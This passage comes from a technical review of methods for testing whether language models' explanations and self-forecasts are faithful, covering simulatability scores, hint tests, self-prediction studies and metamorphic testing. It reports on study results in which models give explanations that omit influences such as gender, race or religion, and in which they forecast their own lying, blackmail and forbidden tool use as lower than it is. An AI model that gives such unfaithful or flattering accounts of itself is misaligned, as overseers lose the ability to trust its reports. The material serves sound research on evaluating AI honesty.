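| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better in every family, by 2 to 4 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. Part of the advantage could come from the reasoning most of these models write before answering. But the Gemma models write none and still had a small, statistically significant advantage.

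The borrowed explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the gain. The original explanations could still be accurate, because two models that reach the same answer may well have similar reasons, and one explanation can then fit both. But an NSG of 35% doesn't measure self-knowledge, since a model with no access to the decision process can score nearly as high. Only the difference between the two columns is relevant to self-knowledge, and even that needs further controls for what models know about AI in general.

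### The case against hints

Mayne and colleagues developed NSG partly out of concern that newer models ignore hints, which leaves few cases to examine in a hint test. They call this the vanishing signal problem and argue that it will also affect tests based on reasoning errors. NSG avoids it by changing features that ought to matter, such as a patient's age, so even a very capable model should sometimes change its answer.

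Mayne, Kang and colleagues write in a LessWrong post that Claude Opus 4 had begun to reliably ignore such cues, and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its report on that model, Anthropic stated that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

Planted cues still change some models' answers. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) used two sets of cues that changed the answers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to general-knowledge questions 35% and 16% of the time. Young's hints also changed thousands of answers from models with downloadable weights. The argument that these effects will disappear is even weaker for factors that already occur in the input. Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions depended slightly on the applicant's religion without any planted hint, and there is no obvious reason why such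 influences should disappear as models become better at reasoning.

NSG could also become harder to measure as predictors improve. If they are right 95% of the time without an explanation, a sample of 1,000 predictions will contain only 50 errors. Each error that an explanation corrects will then add 2 percentage points to the sample's NSG, so a few lucky guesses could change the score substantially.

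### Dependence on the predictor

NSG depends on both the explanation and the model that reads it. The table below shows the results for each predictor, averaged over the reference models. The two closed predictors, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, made fewer predictions than the others. The values in the NSG column come from applying the formula to the published accuracies. The last two columns show how often the predictor expected a different answer when the reference model gave the same one.

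| Predictor | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | NSG | False changes without | False changes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

The stronger predictors made better guesses without the explanations and gained less from them. A tester who used only Gemini 3 Flash would report an NSG about a third lower than one who used Gemma 3 27B. But the five predictors ranked the reference models similarly, and leaving out any one predictor hardly changed the combined ranking. NSG is therefore more useful for comparing models under the same predictors than as an absolute measure of faithfulness.

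The false changes suggest that an explanation could raise accuracy without being informative. Predictors who see two slightly different questions tend to expect different answers, and explanations make them less likely to do so. Suppose that a model gives the same answer in 80 of 100 pairs. Without an explanation, the predictor wrongly expects a change in 28 of those 80 and correctly expects a change in 12 of the other 20, for an accuracy of 52 + 12 = 64%. After reading a confident but empty explanation, the predictor expects fewer changes in both groups, 14 in the 80 pairs and 8 in the 20. Its accuracy rises to 66 + 8 = 74%, and NSG is 10 / 36 ≈ 28%.

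These numbers are invented, and the real explanations were evidently informative in cases such as the saleswoman's. A tester could measure the effect by adding a simple predictor that always predicts the same answer. If the other predictors can't beat it even with explanations, much of the gain from explanations may come from correcting a habitual error in their predictions.

### The choice of questions

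The choice of second question also affects the score. Many earlier tests changed one feature at a time, which can produce impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues applied Matton and colleagues' method to breast cancer records, it changed a patient's age from her sixties to her thirties but still listed her as having reached menopause at 40 or later. Using pairs of real records avoids this problem and can also test whether an explanation covers combinations of features, such as a low salary that matters only for an experienced employee.

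Changing two features at once makes a failure harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned over $50,000, and gave her job as an executive as the main reason. It predicted the opposite for a black divorced woman with the same job. The explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it may have left out the influence of one or both. To find out which, a tester would have to change them separately and run each version several times.

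In an experiment where the questions differed by up to five features, NSG also fell as the questions became less alike. An explanation of one decision naturally gives less information about a very different case. But there is no correct distance between questions, so two studies that choose different pairs can report different scores for the same model.

The subject makes an even larger difference. The average NSG was 43% on diabetes records but 6% on Moral Machines. All four Gemma 3 models had negative scores on Moral Machines, including −30% for Gemma 3 12B, so their explanations made the predictors worse. Mayne and colleagues also tried questions about social stereotypes that did not come from a table, and had a language model write the second questions. On these questions, Qwen 3 32B scored 9% and Gemma 3 27B scored 3%, compared with about 35% for each in the main experiment.

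These results don't show whether tables make explanations more useful or social and moral questions make them less useful, because the two differences occur together. They also don't cover open-ended writing, where a predictor would have to anticipate more than a choice between two answers. Karvonen and colleagues used a similar comparison for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations, but gave the predictor evidence from the model's internal activity instead of a self-explanation. None of the three tools they tried helped the predictor identify which prompt edits would change the behaviour.

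Hase and Potts found a similar gap between narrow and general questions when they trained models to write more predictive chains of thought. Training raised a reader's accuracy by 35 percentage points on whether a planted cue had changed the answer, but by only 2 points on more varied questions, such as those asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely. They kept only questions on which the trained model and the reader disagreed about the correct answer, so that the reader could not succeed just by answering the question.

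An average over ordinary questions can also miss a small bias. Suppose an explanation omits religion, and changing the applicant's religion alters 4% of decisions. A predictor who trusts the explanation will expect the same decision for both versions of each application and be right for 96% of the pairs. The explanation would score very well on this measure, even though testing the unstated-factor relation on enough pairs could expose the omission.

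### Judging a single explanation

A positive NSG does not mean that a particular explanation is faithful. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanations may have corrected 10 of every 100 predictions and made none wrong, or corrected 25 and made 15 wrong. The difference matters to a doctor reading a single explanation.

Mayne and colleagues identify the worst explanations by finding cases where all five predictors were wrong. The conference abstract of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls these explanations "egregiously misleading" and says they make up 5% to 15% of the total, depending on the model. For GPT-5.2, they account for about 43% of all the predictors' errors (7.7% out of 17.9%), so the predictors were often wrong on the same cases.

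The definition uses only the predictions made with the explanation. If all five predictors would have been wrong anyway, the explanation was unhelpful but did not mislead them. Hase and Potts use a stricter definition, under which an explanation is actively harmful only if the reader was right without it and wrong with it. The 5% to 15% figure may therefore include many explanations that were merely unhelpful.

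In one of the clearest failures, a car can either continue into a barrier and kill its four male passengers, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, arguing that a car should not swerve into pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same after stating a similar principle. But each model answered each version only once, so a tester would need to repeat both versions before concluding that gender made the difference.

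A model's stated confidence is a rough guide to which explanations to trust. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations improved predictions by 17 percentage points when its stated confidence was high and by 9 when it was medium. The other closed models showed the same pattern, but the smaller open ones did not show it consistently.

Some explanations can't be judged from a single follow-up answer. In another crash scenario, GPT-5.2 wrote that the two outcomes were equivalent and that it had picked one arbitrarily. Either answer to the follow-up question would be consistent with that explanation. The tester would have to submit both versions of the scenario many times and check whether the choice depended on who would die.

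## Comparing what a model says it would do with what it does

Most people would take the claim "I do not give in to pushback" to mean that a model rarely abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Testing that requires a rate, so the tester applies the forecast relation to a whole class of inputs. Suppose a model forecasts that it would abandon a correct answer in 5 of 100 such conversations. The tester holds 100 of them, each in a new session, and the model gives in 20 times. If the forecast were right, the expected number would be 5, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 2.2, so the result is nearly 7 standard deviations too high.

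A correct forecast is harder to interpret. The model might have information about itself, or it might have learned from its training text that AI models give in at about that rate.

### Predicting single answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, designed an experiment to separate these two possibilities. It has four steps:

1. Collect a model's answers to short prompts, such as an unfinished sentence or a number sequence.
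2. Fine-tune the model (train it further) on 30,000 questions about its own answers, such as what the second character would be or whether the number would be even. Asking for the whole answer would be too easy, because the model could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and simply respond to the prompt.
3. Fine-tune a second model on the same facts about the first.
4. Have both models predict the first model's answers to new kinds of prompts, without a chain of thought.

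The second model predicted the first model's answers less accurately than the first model did. If the predictions came only from the training examples, the two should have done equally well. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was correct 49.4% of the time about its own answers, and Llama was correct 36.6% of the time about GPT-4o's. More training examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama's answers only to about 35%.

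Binder and colleagues then changed the behaviour of the self-predicting GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new questions about itself in the training data. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%, so it had not just memorised facts about how it used to behave.

These abilities were narrow. Before the special training, GPT-4o's accuracy was 32.6%, about what it would get by always guessing the most common answer. Even trained models could not predict the length of their responses or the main character of a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates its answer internally and then reports the property it was asked about, which would work only for short answers. Models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they themselves would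 change an answer when asked "Are you sure?": Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

### Describing habits acquired in training

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025) that models could also describe a behaviour they had been fine-tuned to show, even though the training never described it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to make risky choices, which described its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries as "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives another, in which a model trained on insecure programs stated that "The code I write is insecure".

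Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiments on smaller open models. Answers correctly described the trained behaviour 100% of the time for risky choices, 82% to 85% for insecure code, and 56% to 72% for a game in which the model had learned to make the other player say a certain word. For comparison, when the researchers applied the change learned from one of the first two tasks and asked about the other, the figure was 10% to 22%.

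Bozoukov and colleagues also produced these descriptions by adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. Training might simply make the idea of risk more likely to come up everywhere, including in the model's choices and its descriptions of itself, without either influencing the other. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* treats a similar result as evidence of an introspective mechanism. Asking the same model how other AI models choose between lotteries would help decide between these explanations. If it calls them all risk-seeking, its answer about itself is no evidence of self-knowledge.

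The same check would be useful for the strongest positive result. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 15 versions of GPT-4.1. Some had become broadly harmful after training on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, and others had then received corrective training. Each version rated its own harmfulness, and these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with measured harmfulness. A general idea of how AI models behave can't explain this, since all 15 versions would then have given themselves the same rating. But a model that has learned to give bad answers might call anything harmful, including itself.

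The self-ratings also overstated the recovery. On scales from 0 to 1, corrective training lowered the trivia models' measured harmfulness from 0.71 to 0.43 and their self-rated harmfulness from 0.62 to 0.14. The scales are not strictly comparable, because the measured score uses the worst of ten responses to each prompt, but someone relying on the self-ratings would still think the training had worked much better than it had.

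### Forecasts of nine kinds of behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested ordinary habits that nobody had deliberately trained the models to have or to predict. They tested nine models from six labs and ran three of them both with and without reasoning, so their results have twelve entries.

Three of the nine evaluations use exam questions to measure how often the model answers correctly, how often it gives in when a user disputes a correct answer, and how often it picks an option that it believes is wrong but that earns more points. The other six cover demographic discrimination, lying under pressure, using forbidden tools, breaking an airline's booking policy, handing customers over to human staff, and committing harmful acts such as blackmail in staged scenarios.

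Blandfort and Pawar divided each evaluation into conditions, such as exam subjects, and measured the rate of the behaviour in each. They then compared these rates with predictions, mainly by correlation, which shows whether the predictions are higher in conditions where the behaviour is more common. Suppose a model gives in to 10% of objections in law, 30% in chemistry and 50% in history. Predictions of 20%, 40% and 60% have a correlation of 1 with these rates, although each is 10 points too high. A prediction of 30% for every subject has the correct average, but its correlation is counted as zero.

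The table gives the average correlation for all fifteen prediction methods.

| Information available | Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| Description of the situation | The model, on which of two values it would put first | +0.09 |
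| Description of the situation | The model, on which of two situations is likelier to lead it to act | +0.22 |
| The model's rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's rates in other conditions | Another model, given the rates as examples | +0.28 |
| The model's rates in other conditions | Another model, given the rates as a block of text | +0.30 |
| Exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
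| Exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Exact test items | Other models, each about itself | +0.35 |
| Exact test items | The model, choosing between two items | +0.22 |
| Invented scenarios | The model's behaviour in them | +0.14 |
| Invented scenarios based on the test items | The model's behaviour in them | +0.11 |
| Other models' answers from the description | Average of what they say about themselves | +0.10 |
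| Other models' measured rates | Average of their behaviour | +0.53 |

When the models saw only a description, their forecasts of their own behavior were almost useless. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, forecast that it would give in to pushback 0% of the time in every subject. When the models saw the exact test items, the correlation between their forecasts and their behavior rose to +0.24, which on its own might suggest modest self-knowledge.

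### What the controls rule out

The rates contain sampling error, so even a perfect forecast would not reach a correlation of 1. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest correlation possible in each case and dropped cases where the measurements were too noisy. The forecasts made with the test items typically reached 27% of that maximum, so measurement noise does not explain the poor results.

A second difficulty is that models behave alike. They find many of the same exam subjects hard, so a model can forecast its weak subjects without knowing anything about itself. The average behaviour of the other models measures this shared pattern. If it has a correlation of r with a model's behaviour, and the highest possible correlation is c, the share of the reliable variation specific to that model is about

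1 − (r / c)².

With r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, this is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. The share ranged from about 0.04 for exam accuracy, where self-knowledge could add almost nothing, to about 0.97 for the airline's booking policy. The figure of +0.53 for other models' behaviour is therefore a measure of how well someone can predict a model without asking it anything, not a score that self-reports must beat.

The most direct control keeps the test items but asks about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". If a model used private information about itself, its answers should be less accurate when the question is about AI agents in general. Instead, the correlation between stated and actual behaviour was slightly higher for the general question (+0.28) than for the first-person one (+0.24). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.10 in favour of the general question to 0.03 in favour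 of the first-person one, so any advantage of asking about "you" is probably small.

The average of other models' answers about themselves did even better, at +0.35, but this comparison is a little unfair because averaging cancels some of their individual errors, while the target model has only its own answers. A fairer control compares each model's answers with every model's behaviour, one pair at a time. On average, a model's answers about itself correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (+0.25) as with its own (+0.27).

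Blandfort and Pawar applied the same idea to models' records. When six models each read the measured rates of all six, their predictions correlated at +0.24 for their own record and +0.25 for the others'. The useful information was in the record, and the model that produced it used it no better than the other models did.

Self-reports might still contain information that the other models' behaviour does not. After controlling for that behaviour, forecasts made from a description added nothing measurable, and forecasts made from the test items added a correlation of +0.12. This correlation is statistically significant, but it could equally come from careful reading of the items or from self-knowledge.

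The results varied between evaluations. Self-knowledge should show up in the two airline evaluations, where much of the behaviour was specific to each model. There, answers to the question about "you" correlated better with behaviour than answers to the general question did (+0.11 against −0.09 for breaking policy, and +0.22 against +0.02 for handing customers over). But each correlation covers only seven conditions per model, and other models' answers about themselves did at least about as well (+0.24 and +0.21).

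The near-zero result for descriptions also needs caution, because even a model's actual behaviour in scenarios written from the same descriptions predicted the test results at only +0.14. A model could know its habits well and still fail to forecast its behaviour on particular test items. The comparisons that use the exact items avoid this problem, at least for the short exchanges, since in the longer tasks the model saw only the opening situation.

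The larger models were not clearly better at predicting their own behavior. Their forecasts from descriptions had a correlation only 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest advantage remains possible.

### Replacing "you" with "a capable AI agent"

The word "you" consistently made the answers more flattering. In the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, forecasts from a description were 15 percentage points lower for "you" than for AI agents in general, and forecasts made with the test items in view were 9 points lower. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, of the forecasts from descriptions for five evaluations. A negative error means the forecast was too low. The shifts come from unrounded figures.

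| Behaviour | Error for "you" | Error for AI agents in general | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to pushback | −8 | +5 | −13 |
| Picking wrong answers for points | −2 | +31 | −32 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 | −14 |
| Harmful acts in staged scenarios | −33 | −17 | −17 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | −8 | −15 | +7 |

The shift reverses for exam accuracy, where a high rate makes the model look good, so the models were not simply giving lower numbers for themselves. But the more flattering answer was sometimes the more accurate one. On picking wrong answers for points, the models were nearly right about their own average rate and far too pessimistic about AI agents in general. Across all nine evaluations, asking about AI agents in general removed most of the downward bias (the average error was −7 points instead of −19), but the typical error was about as large.

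A tester can turn this comparison into a metamorphic relation, although Blandfort and Pawar do not use the term. In the source input, the tester asks the model how often "you" would do something, and in the follow-up input, how often a capable AI agent would. The answers can differ, since a lower first-person figure may be accurate for a model that behaves better than most. But if the first-person answer contains information about the model, it should be closer to the model's measured rates than the general answer is, over many conditions in which models differ. If it is no closer, the tester has no reason to treat the first-person answer as a statement about that model.

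Another version needs no behavioural measurements. Suppose ten models each forecast that they would lie in 5 of 100 situations and that the average for the ten would be 20. Any one model could be right about both numbers, but all ten can't be, because if each lied in 5 situations, the average would be 5. The question has to name the comparison group, because if it asks only about "AI agents in general", all ten could truthfully rate themselves above weaker models outside the group.

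The tester should change only the subject. Blandfort and Pawar's original pair of questions also differed in other wording, so they ran a stricter comparison on six smaller models. When the description addressed the model as "you" and only the final question changed, the correlation was +0.11 for the first-person question and +0.19 for the general one. When they also rewrote the description in the third person, the correlations were +0.07 and +0.06. The general question's advantage therefore depended on the wording, but the first-person question had no clear advantage in either version.

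In the version with "you" in the description, 72% of the first-person answers were also exactly zero, compared with 49% of the general ones. Models may read "How often would you lie?" as a question about rules, which they would naturally answer with "never", and read the same question about AI agents as a request for an estimate. The first-person answer would then be a statement of policy rather than a false forecast, but it would still mislead anyone who used it to predict behaviour. Pushing models to give answers above zero did not help, and generally lowered the correlation.

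### Rewording, option order and question format

For the rewording relation, the simplest change is to reverse the answer options. If 1 means "never" and 5 means "always", an answer of 2 should become 4 when the scale is reversed. A model that always picks the first option answers "never" in one version and "always" in the other. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) uses both orders for every question. *QSTN* (2025), software for running questionnaires on language models, can also replace words with synonyms, paraphrase the question or remove the "don't know" option. Removing an option can itself change the result, because a model that had chosen it must now answer differently.

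Some self-descriptions stay consistent when the questions are thoroughly reworded. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) wrote three questionnaires with no sentences in common to measure two traits: how readily a model claims distress or flaws, and how readily it claims warmth and a sense of meaning. Across 41 models, scores for the same trait correlated at 0.84 between questionnaires, and repeating one questionnaire eight months after the original survey gave a correlation of 0.93.

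These scores are averages over 24 questions. A statistic that Plisiecki and colleagues calculated for individual questions was much less stable. Its correlation with the original values was 0.54 when they repeated the questions, 0.39 when they paraphrased them and 0.11 when they replaced each question with a different one on the same theme. A tester who rewords one question may therefore find a violation even if the model's overall profile is steady.

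Stable scores can also depend on whom the model is describing. The quarter of models that claimed the least distress had an average agreement of 0.19 with statements of distress when answering as themselves and 0.47 when answering as a typical person. The gap is not a violation in itself, and no observable behaviour would settle whether a claim of distress is true.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' self-descriptions with their behaviour. The questionnaire covered habits that people notice in chatbots, such as refusing ambiguous requests or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times, and 151 people rated samples of the models' replies to ordinary prompts. The models' scores hardly changed between runs, with correlations of at least 0.965, but their average correlation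 with the human ratings was 0.09.

Noise in the ratings capped the possible correlation at 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait, so noise cannot explain a correlation near zero. People rated caution more reliably than any other trait, yet the models' own ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with theirs. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it much more guarded than average. Wordiness may be an exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but with 25 models the confidence interval includes zero.

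Contreras also tested the same habits in a second format, by having models choose one of four responses to a scenario. Scores from the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.067. Plisiecki and colleagues found much better agreement when they changed the sentences but kept the rating scales. Switching from a rating to a choice between actions is a larger change, and it comes closer to comparing how a model describes a habit with whether it has that habit.

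Whether a model appears to act on its stated values can also depend on which answers the test allows. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by choosing between them in pairs. They then compared these rankings with the models' choices in concrete dilemmas. When the models had to pick one value from every pair, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. When the models could also answer "equal" or "depends", and the researchers excluded those answers, it rose to about 0.7. Allowing the same answers in the dilemmas brought the correlation close to zero or below for many models, because too few clear choices remained.

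Forcing a choice can be useful when the options sound equally good. In tests of nine models, *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) found a strong tendency to give flattering answers on rating scales, and a much weaker one when the models had to choose between equally desirable statements.

Blandfort and Pawar found an especially clear example of a forecast that depended on wording. When given a general description, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite forecast that it would pick the option with more points 75% of the time on average. When the researchers explained exactly what the test measured, including that the model believed this option to be wrong, its forecast fell to 0%. The extra detail means the two questions are not quite equivalent, but both forecasts were about the same behaviour, so at least one was badly wrong.

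A model that always answers "never" passes any rewording test, and many models answered this way when asked about using forbidden tools. In one test, Llama 4 Maverick answered zero for all 23 conditions in both formal and informal English. Its answers were useful, with a correlation of 0.47, only when the prompt combined slang with a remark that models do this all the time. The same prompt failed on the other models.

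### Why the findings differ

The successes of Binder and colleagues involved predicting a short answer to a single prompt, while the failures in *Strangers to Themselves* involved predicting how often something happens across many conversations, so the two results don't conflict. Blandfort and Pawar checked this by giving four models the same kind of training that Binder and colleagues used. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on single prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its forecasts from descriptions only rose from +0.18 to +0.19. The other three models showed the same pattern.

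Their tentative explanation is that a model computes its answer to a prompt while reading it, so training can teach the model to report a property of that answer. No single computation contains a rate across hundreds of conversations. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that the text a model first learns from cannot include the model's own behaviour, because that behaviour does not exist yet. Later training might supply some of that information, judging by the models that described their insecure code.

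The experiments on trained habits require much less detail. A model can pass by producing one word, such as "risk-seeking", about a strong habit that distinguishes it from its earlier version, without identifying the situations in which it takes more risks. Conversely, Blandfort and Pawar's correlations don't measure whether a model knows its overall rate, only whether it knows how the rate varies. Contreras's comparison between models could have detected knowledge of the overall rate, but found little.

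The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that evidence for models having private information about themselves is mixed, even for narrow predictions. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers, and neither predicted the effects on its own answers better than the other model did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models could identify their own temperature setting no better than they could identify other models'.

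In both designs, models had no advantage in predicting their own responses to pushback. After the training used by Binder and colleagues, Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting when Llama would back down. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models that saw the exact questions could partly predict the subjects in which they would give in (+0.37). They did slightly better when asked about AI agents in general (+0.43), and the other models' measured behaviour was a much better guide than either (+0.67).

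## False alarms and false passes

When a model's decision contradicts its explanation, the explanation may be unfaithful or the test may have gone wrong. A false alarm is a violation caused by something other than an unfaithful self-description. A false pass occurs when the relation holds even though the self-description was unfaithful or carried no information about the model. These errors are hard to count because nobody can look up what produced an answer. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) therefore treats every existing measure of faithfulness as a proxy.

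The largest count comes from ordinary language tasks, where people can check the answers. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) searched 1,024 papers, catalogued 191 metamorphic relations and ran 36 of them with their tool LLMorph. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two things in a text. About 18% of 561,000 tests produced violations. These models are old, so the figure is a poor guide to current failure rates, but testers can still make the same mistakes.

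The three researchers then reviewed a sample of violations by hand and judged about 62% of them to be real faults. The paper gives the sample size as 967 in one place and 937 in another. They drew up to three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that failed constantly counted no more than one that rarely failed. Because the 62% is an average over combinations, the share of all violations that were real could be higher or lower. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), a shorter paper on the tool, puts the share of false alarms between 0% and 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

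### How a test goes wrong

Faulty edits were the most common cause of the false alarms. Under one relation, misspelling a word should not change the answer, but in one test the software turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile, which made the question hard to understand. Someone testing a loan model can make a similar mistake by rewording "pays 1,575 a month on existing debts" as "pays 1,575 on existing debts", which turns a monthly payment into a total and gives the model a good reason to change its decision. An edit can also change too little. If the tester lowers the debts in one box but a note elsewhere on the form still gives the old figure, the model may reasonably decline the loan again.

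Sometimes an edit makes the intended change but also introduces a second one. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) tested small text classifiers by deleting the word that most influenced each answer. On film reviews, this changed the answer of one model, DistilBERT, in 17.57% of attempts. After they discarded edits that altered the meaning or read unnaturally, the figure fell to 1.71%. Human reviewers found 43.5% of the sentences in a sample of such deletions fluent, so the models may often have reacted to broken grammar instead of the missing word.

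Deleting the line "Treasurer, Muslim Students' Society" from a résumé removes a sign of the applicant's religion, but also evidence of bookkeeping experience. If the model then rejects the applicant, its explanation that the applicant lacks financial experience may be accurate. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" instead would keep the experience the same.

Even when the edit is sound, the tester can misread the outputs. LLMorph gives two free-text answers a similarity score and treats them as equivalent if the score is above 0.8. The score was often too low when one answer was "unknown" and the other meant the same in different words, which caused 31% of the false alarms in question answering. Terragni points out that the similarity score effectively becomes part of the oracle. In an audit of explanations, the tester more often has to decide whether a text mentions a factor. "Property values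 in this area are falling" might refer to the postcode, and a judge who misses the reference will wrongly report an omission.

Finally, a correct model may not need to satisfy the relation. David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity", so a model can correctly give either answer. Requiring the same answer twice is a mistake here, however well the software compares the answers. Cho and colleagues classed such cases as comparison errors and attributed only one violation in the sample to a nonsensical relation. With explanations, this error occurs when the tester expects something that the explanation doesn't imply.

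### True explanations that fail

Suppose a model declines every applicant whose debt payments exceed 40% of income, and also every applicant who has been in their job for less than a year. One applicant fails both tests:

| Debt payments | Time in job | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 45% of income | 6 months | Decline |
| 20% of income | 6 months | Decline |
| 45% of income | 6 years | Decline |
| 20% of income | 6 years | Approve |

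Changing one factor at a time can produce both a false alarm and a false pass when two factors are each enough for a refusal. Suppose an applicant's debts and time in the job are two such factors, but the model explains only that the debts are too high. The explanation is true, but the model still declines when the tester lowers only the debts, so a tester who expected an approval wrongly reports a violation. The model also declines when only the time in the job changes, so the unstated-factor relation holds even though the explanation left out a sufficient reason.

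Testing every combination would solve this, but ten factors with two values each have 1,024 combinations. The tester can instead start from an application that the model approves and worsen one factor at a time, which takes only eleven versions. In the example, either change alone leads to a refusal, so the tester learns that each reason is sufficient on its own. This approach can still miss factors that matter only in combination.

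Results are also hard to interpret when a model uses a cue only to check its answer. It might solve a chemistry problem, arrive at B and then remark that a professor also favours B. If it chooses B equally often without the professor's opinion, its account is accurate. If removing the opinion changes the answer, the opinion may have determined the choice of B, or it may have prompted the model to check its work and find a mistake. In the second case, the corrected calculation is a real reason for choosing B, even though the professor's opinion prompted the correction.

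Better test questions can rule out some of these explanations. *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and its hints suggest wrong answers, so an honest check should not lead to the hinted answer. Its questions are also open-ended, because a model that switches at random among four options will often pick the hinted one.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used a different design in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten trials, along with clues to the correct answers. The answers were whole numbers that a model was unlikely to guess, so a correct answer probably came from the clue. This isn't certain, because a model that can solve a problem in 5% of attempts will still fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

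### Errors by the judge

Most large studies use a language model or keyword search to decide whether an explanation acknowledges a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three such methods on the 10,276 chains of thought from the hint experiment described earlier. Claude found acknowledgments in 70% of them, the keyword search alone in 74%, and the keyword search with its panel of models in 83%.

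For the hint from a Stanford professor, the keyword search with its panel accepted 97% of 2,034 chains of thought and Claude accepted 54%. The panel method accepted 883 that Claude rejected, while the reverse happened only twice. They agreed on 56.5% of cases, but two judges who accepted at these rates would agree on 53.7% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore

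κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06,

on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On this hint, one judge's verdict provides almost no confirmation of the other's.

In a typical disputed case, the model notes that the professor suggested B, then states that careful analysis also leads to B. Only the keyword search accepts this response. Young considers both verdicts defensible. Claude's rejection is more useful for a metamorphic test, because the response implies that the model would have chosen B anyway, and the test can check this by removing the professor's opinion.

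Young had no human labels, so the comparison doesn't show which judge was most accurate. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava labelled 100 chains of thought by hand and compared the labels with the verdicts of two language models. Their published percentages imply the following counts:

| Judge | Mentions found | Mentions missed | Mentions wrongly reported | Correct verdicts |
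|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 16 | 11 | 9 | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 16 | 12 | 1 | 87% |

An accuracy of 80% is lower than the 84% that a judge would have scored by answering "not mentioned" every time. The table also shows that accuracy on individual cases is a poor guide to how well a judge estimates the overall rate. The errors of gpt-oss-20b nearly cancel out, so it reports 14 mentions when there were 16. GPT-4o makes fewer errors, but nearly all of them are missed mentions, so it reports only 5. In this small sample, the less accurate judge gives a better estimate of how often explanations leave out the hint.

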